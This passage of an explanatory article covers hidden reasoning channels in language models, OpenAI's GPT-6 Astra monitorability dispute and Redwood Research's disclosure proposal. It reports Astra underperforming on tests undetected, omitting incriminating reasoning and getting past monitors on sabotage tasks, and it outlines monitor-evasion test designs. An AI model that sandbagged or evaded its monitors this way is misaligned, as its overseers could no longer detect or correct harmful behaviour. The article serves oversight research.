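DiffusionGemma also has a continuous channel beside its text, but the channel feeds back soft tokens rather than hidden states. Engels and colleagues show that the model computes a soft token for every position in the block, using the usual weighted average of token embeddings at temperatures between 0.8 and 0.4. On the next pass, a small network transforms each soft token and adds the result to the embedding of the token currently at that position.

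The network computes its output entirely from a blend of embeddings, though the output is no longer a blend itself. Apart from this output and the stored keys and values for the earlier text, the model keeps no activations from one pass to the next. A log of the sampled tokens and the full blending weights would therefore capture everything carried between passes. The same isn't true of ordinary soft-token reasoning, where later steps can also attend to activations from earlier ones.

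The soft-token channel also ends with each block. According to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, a block has 256 tokens.

In tests by Engels and colleagues, cutting the blends too far reduced the model's performance. A follow-up, *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, suggests that severe cuts did damage mainly because they gave the model unfamiliar inputs, which made it repeat itself. Allowing 96 passes instead of 48 and adjusting the sampling settings largely prevented this. The full blend therefore doesn't seem essential on those tasks, but it could still matter on others.

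Even with a readable channel, the finished text can give the wrong impression of how the model reached its answer. Engels and colleagues asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told it to answer before explaining. By the fourth pass, its leading answer was 9. Over the next three passes, it filled in the explanation below and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. A reader of the final text would see an answer followed by a justification, although the model had used the justification to correct the answer. When writing code, the model often settled the main loop before the variables that appear above it.

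An overseer would need the intermediate passes to reconstruct that order. At one point, the passes contained a roughly equal mixture of two versions of the text, one with a single-digit answer and the other with a two-digit answer. Engels and colleagues find this somewhat concerning because it resembles a model keeping several lines of reasoning open at once, but they have so far seen it only when the model was working out how much space the text needed.

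The designs differ most in where the hidden information returns and how long its path can continue:

| Design | What returns | Where it goes | Where the unread path ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent depth | The middle block's state | The same block, at the same position | At the next token, with ordinary attention |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | The last hidden state | The next token's input | At the end of the response |
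| Attention Latent Feedback | Outputs from many sublayers | The same or earlier sublayers, at the next token | At the end of the response |
| DiffusionGemma | Soft tokens | The same positions, on the next pass | At the end of the block, or after each pass if the blends count as readable |

### GPT-6 Astra

The debate about hidden channels became public on September 1, 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. The report relied on an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, didn't deny the report.

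Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research responded that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Other critics were less worried about Astra itself, but several feared that OpenAI would normalize the technique and that competitors would take it further, according to Kahn (2026) in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

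A looped transformer can write a chain of thought like any other model, and OpenAI monitors Astra's. The loops add computation for each token the model writes. Kahn's article describes a looped transformer as producing no natural-language output except its final answer, which is wrong as a general description.

Pachocki said that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If he means the depth of one pass, Astra is nothing like a full-bandwidth transformer, whose unread chain would be 10,000 passes long after 10,000 tokens. The figure is hard to use because GPT-4's architecture is also secret. Redwood Research thinks OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. At Redwood's expected rate, ordinary scaling would take about three to five and a half years to add that much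 depth.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). It could control its chain of thought better and was less likely to write down incriminating information. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

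The overview says the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from these adversarial tests. But the system card, as quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decline in monitorability on OpenAI's standard evaluations. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the card calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it at most output lengths, so shorter responses probably don't explain all of it.

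The clearest published figure is a chain-of-thought controllability score, which the trade publication Forkast reports as 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. A model that can better control what it writes can also leave out more of what a monitor needs, although Forkast presents the higher score as an improvement.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* calls the card's claims about hidden codes unjustified. The inference also depends on how much reasoning Astra can do between tokens, so Pachocki's depth figure is important to it. A model with enough hidden depth could work through a harder task without a code in its text.

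There is some evidence that Astra misbehaves less often. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model that is harder to monitor might also receive fewer flags for the same behavior. On September 9, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should consider the results alongside the limits of monitoring.

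The cause of the decline in monitorability is not established. Forkast links it to recurrent depth, but the safety overview gives no cause. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture, while Redwood Research considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. OpenAI's later study of monitorability linked greater control over the text to reinforcement learning and model-generated data, so the jump in controllability points to training at least as much as to looping. Training and looping could also act together, if extra loops let a model decide what to leave out of the text without writing down the decision.

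To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would need to train comparable models with and without the loops, then run the same monitoring tests on both. Testing Astra with different numbers of loops would take less compute but be less conclusive, because the model might perform badly with a number of loops it doesn't usually use.

### Redwood's reporting proposal

On September 10, Redwood Research published a plan for making this kind of evidence public. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to do three things:

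- Report how much hidden reasoning or communication their architectures allow, with outside verification. Redwood suggests opaque serial depth as the main measure.
- Share evidence about monitorability, perhaps every six months, and give outside experts the unredacted results. Those experts would also run their own tests.
- Publish a policy that explains which architectures cause concern, what evidence would show that one is safe to use, and how the company weighs performance against monitorability.

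The reports would cover general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public model from six months earlier. They would include research prototypes, because a company can abandon a prototype more easily than a finished product. Redwood also wants to know roughly how much of a company's research computing and staff goes into these architectures.

Depth can miss activations shared between agents, so Redwood asks companies to describe how their agents communicate. It also suggests comparing a model's abilities with and without a chain of thought. If a new design improved performance without written reasoning much more than it improved performance overall, the model might be doing more of its reasoning outside the visible text.

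For the monitoring tests, Redwood suggests giving a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, then measuring whether it can complete the harmful task without being caught. Testers would start with a simple instruction to avoid detection, then optimize the prompt, and finally fine-tune the model to evade the monitor. Fine-tuning matters because a model might deliberately perform badly on the prompt-based tests.

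Redwood acknowledges that companies would have to disclose some intellectual property, but considers this strongly in the public interest. Competitors could learn something even from one depth figure, since a sudden jump would suggest looping or feedback. To limit disclosure, outside verifiers could interview employees and offer them a way to report false claims, without seeing the architecture. The monitoring tests would probably take more resources than the depth calculation, because they require fine-tuning, computing time and access to models that a company may not have released.

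Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer less visible reasoning. Kahn points out that hiding part of the reasoning makes a model harder to copy by training another model on its outputs. In its case for disclosure, Redwood cites *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI report, for the claim that some architectural changes could significantly reduce monitorability.

Parts of the proposal have precedents in the Astra dispute. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 was a rough depth report, though without outside verification or a public model for comparison. He said OpenAI would share more about the architecture later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged him to lead work on an industry standard with "thoughtful technical specifications". Such a standard could include a depth limit, which would easily identify a full-bandwidth transformer. For a model like Astra, whose depth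 may have grown by only a factor of two or three, the monitoring results would be more informative than the depth figure, especially if they included results for a matched model without the loops.
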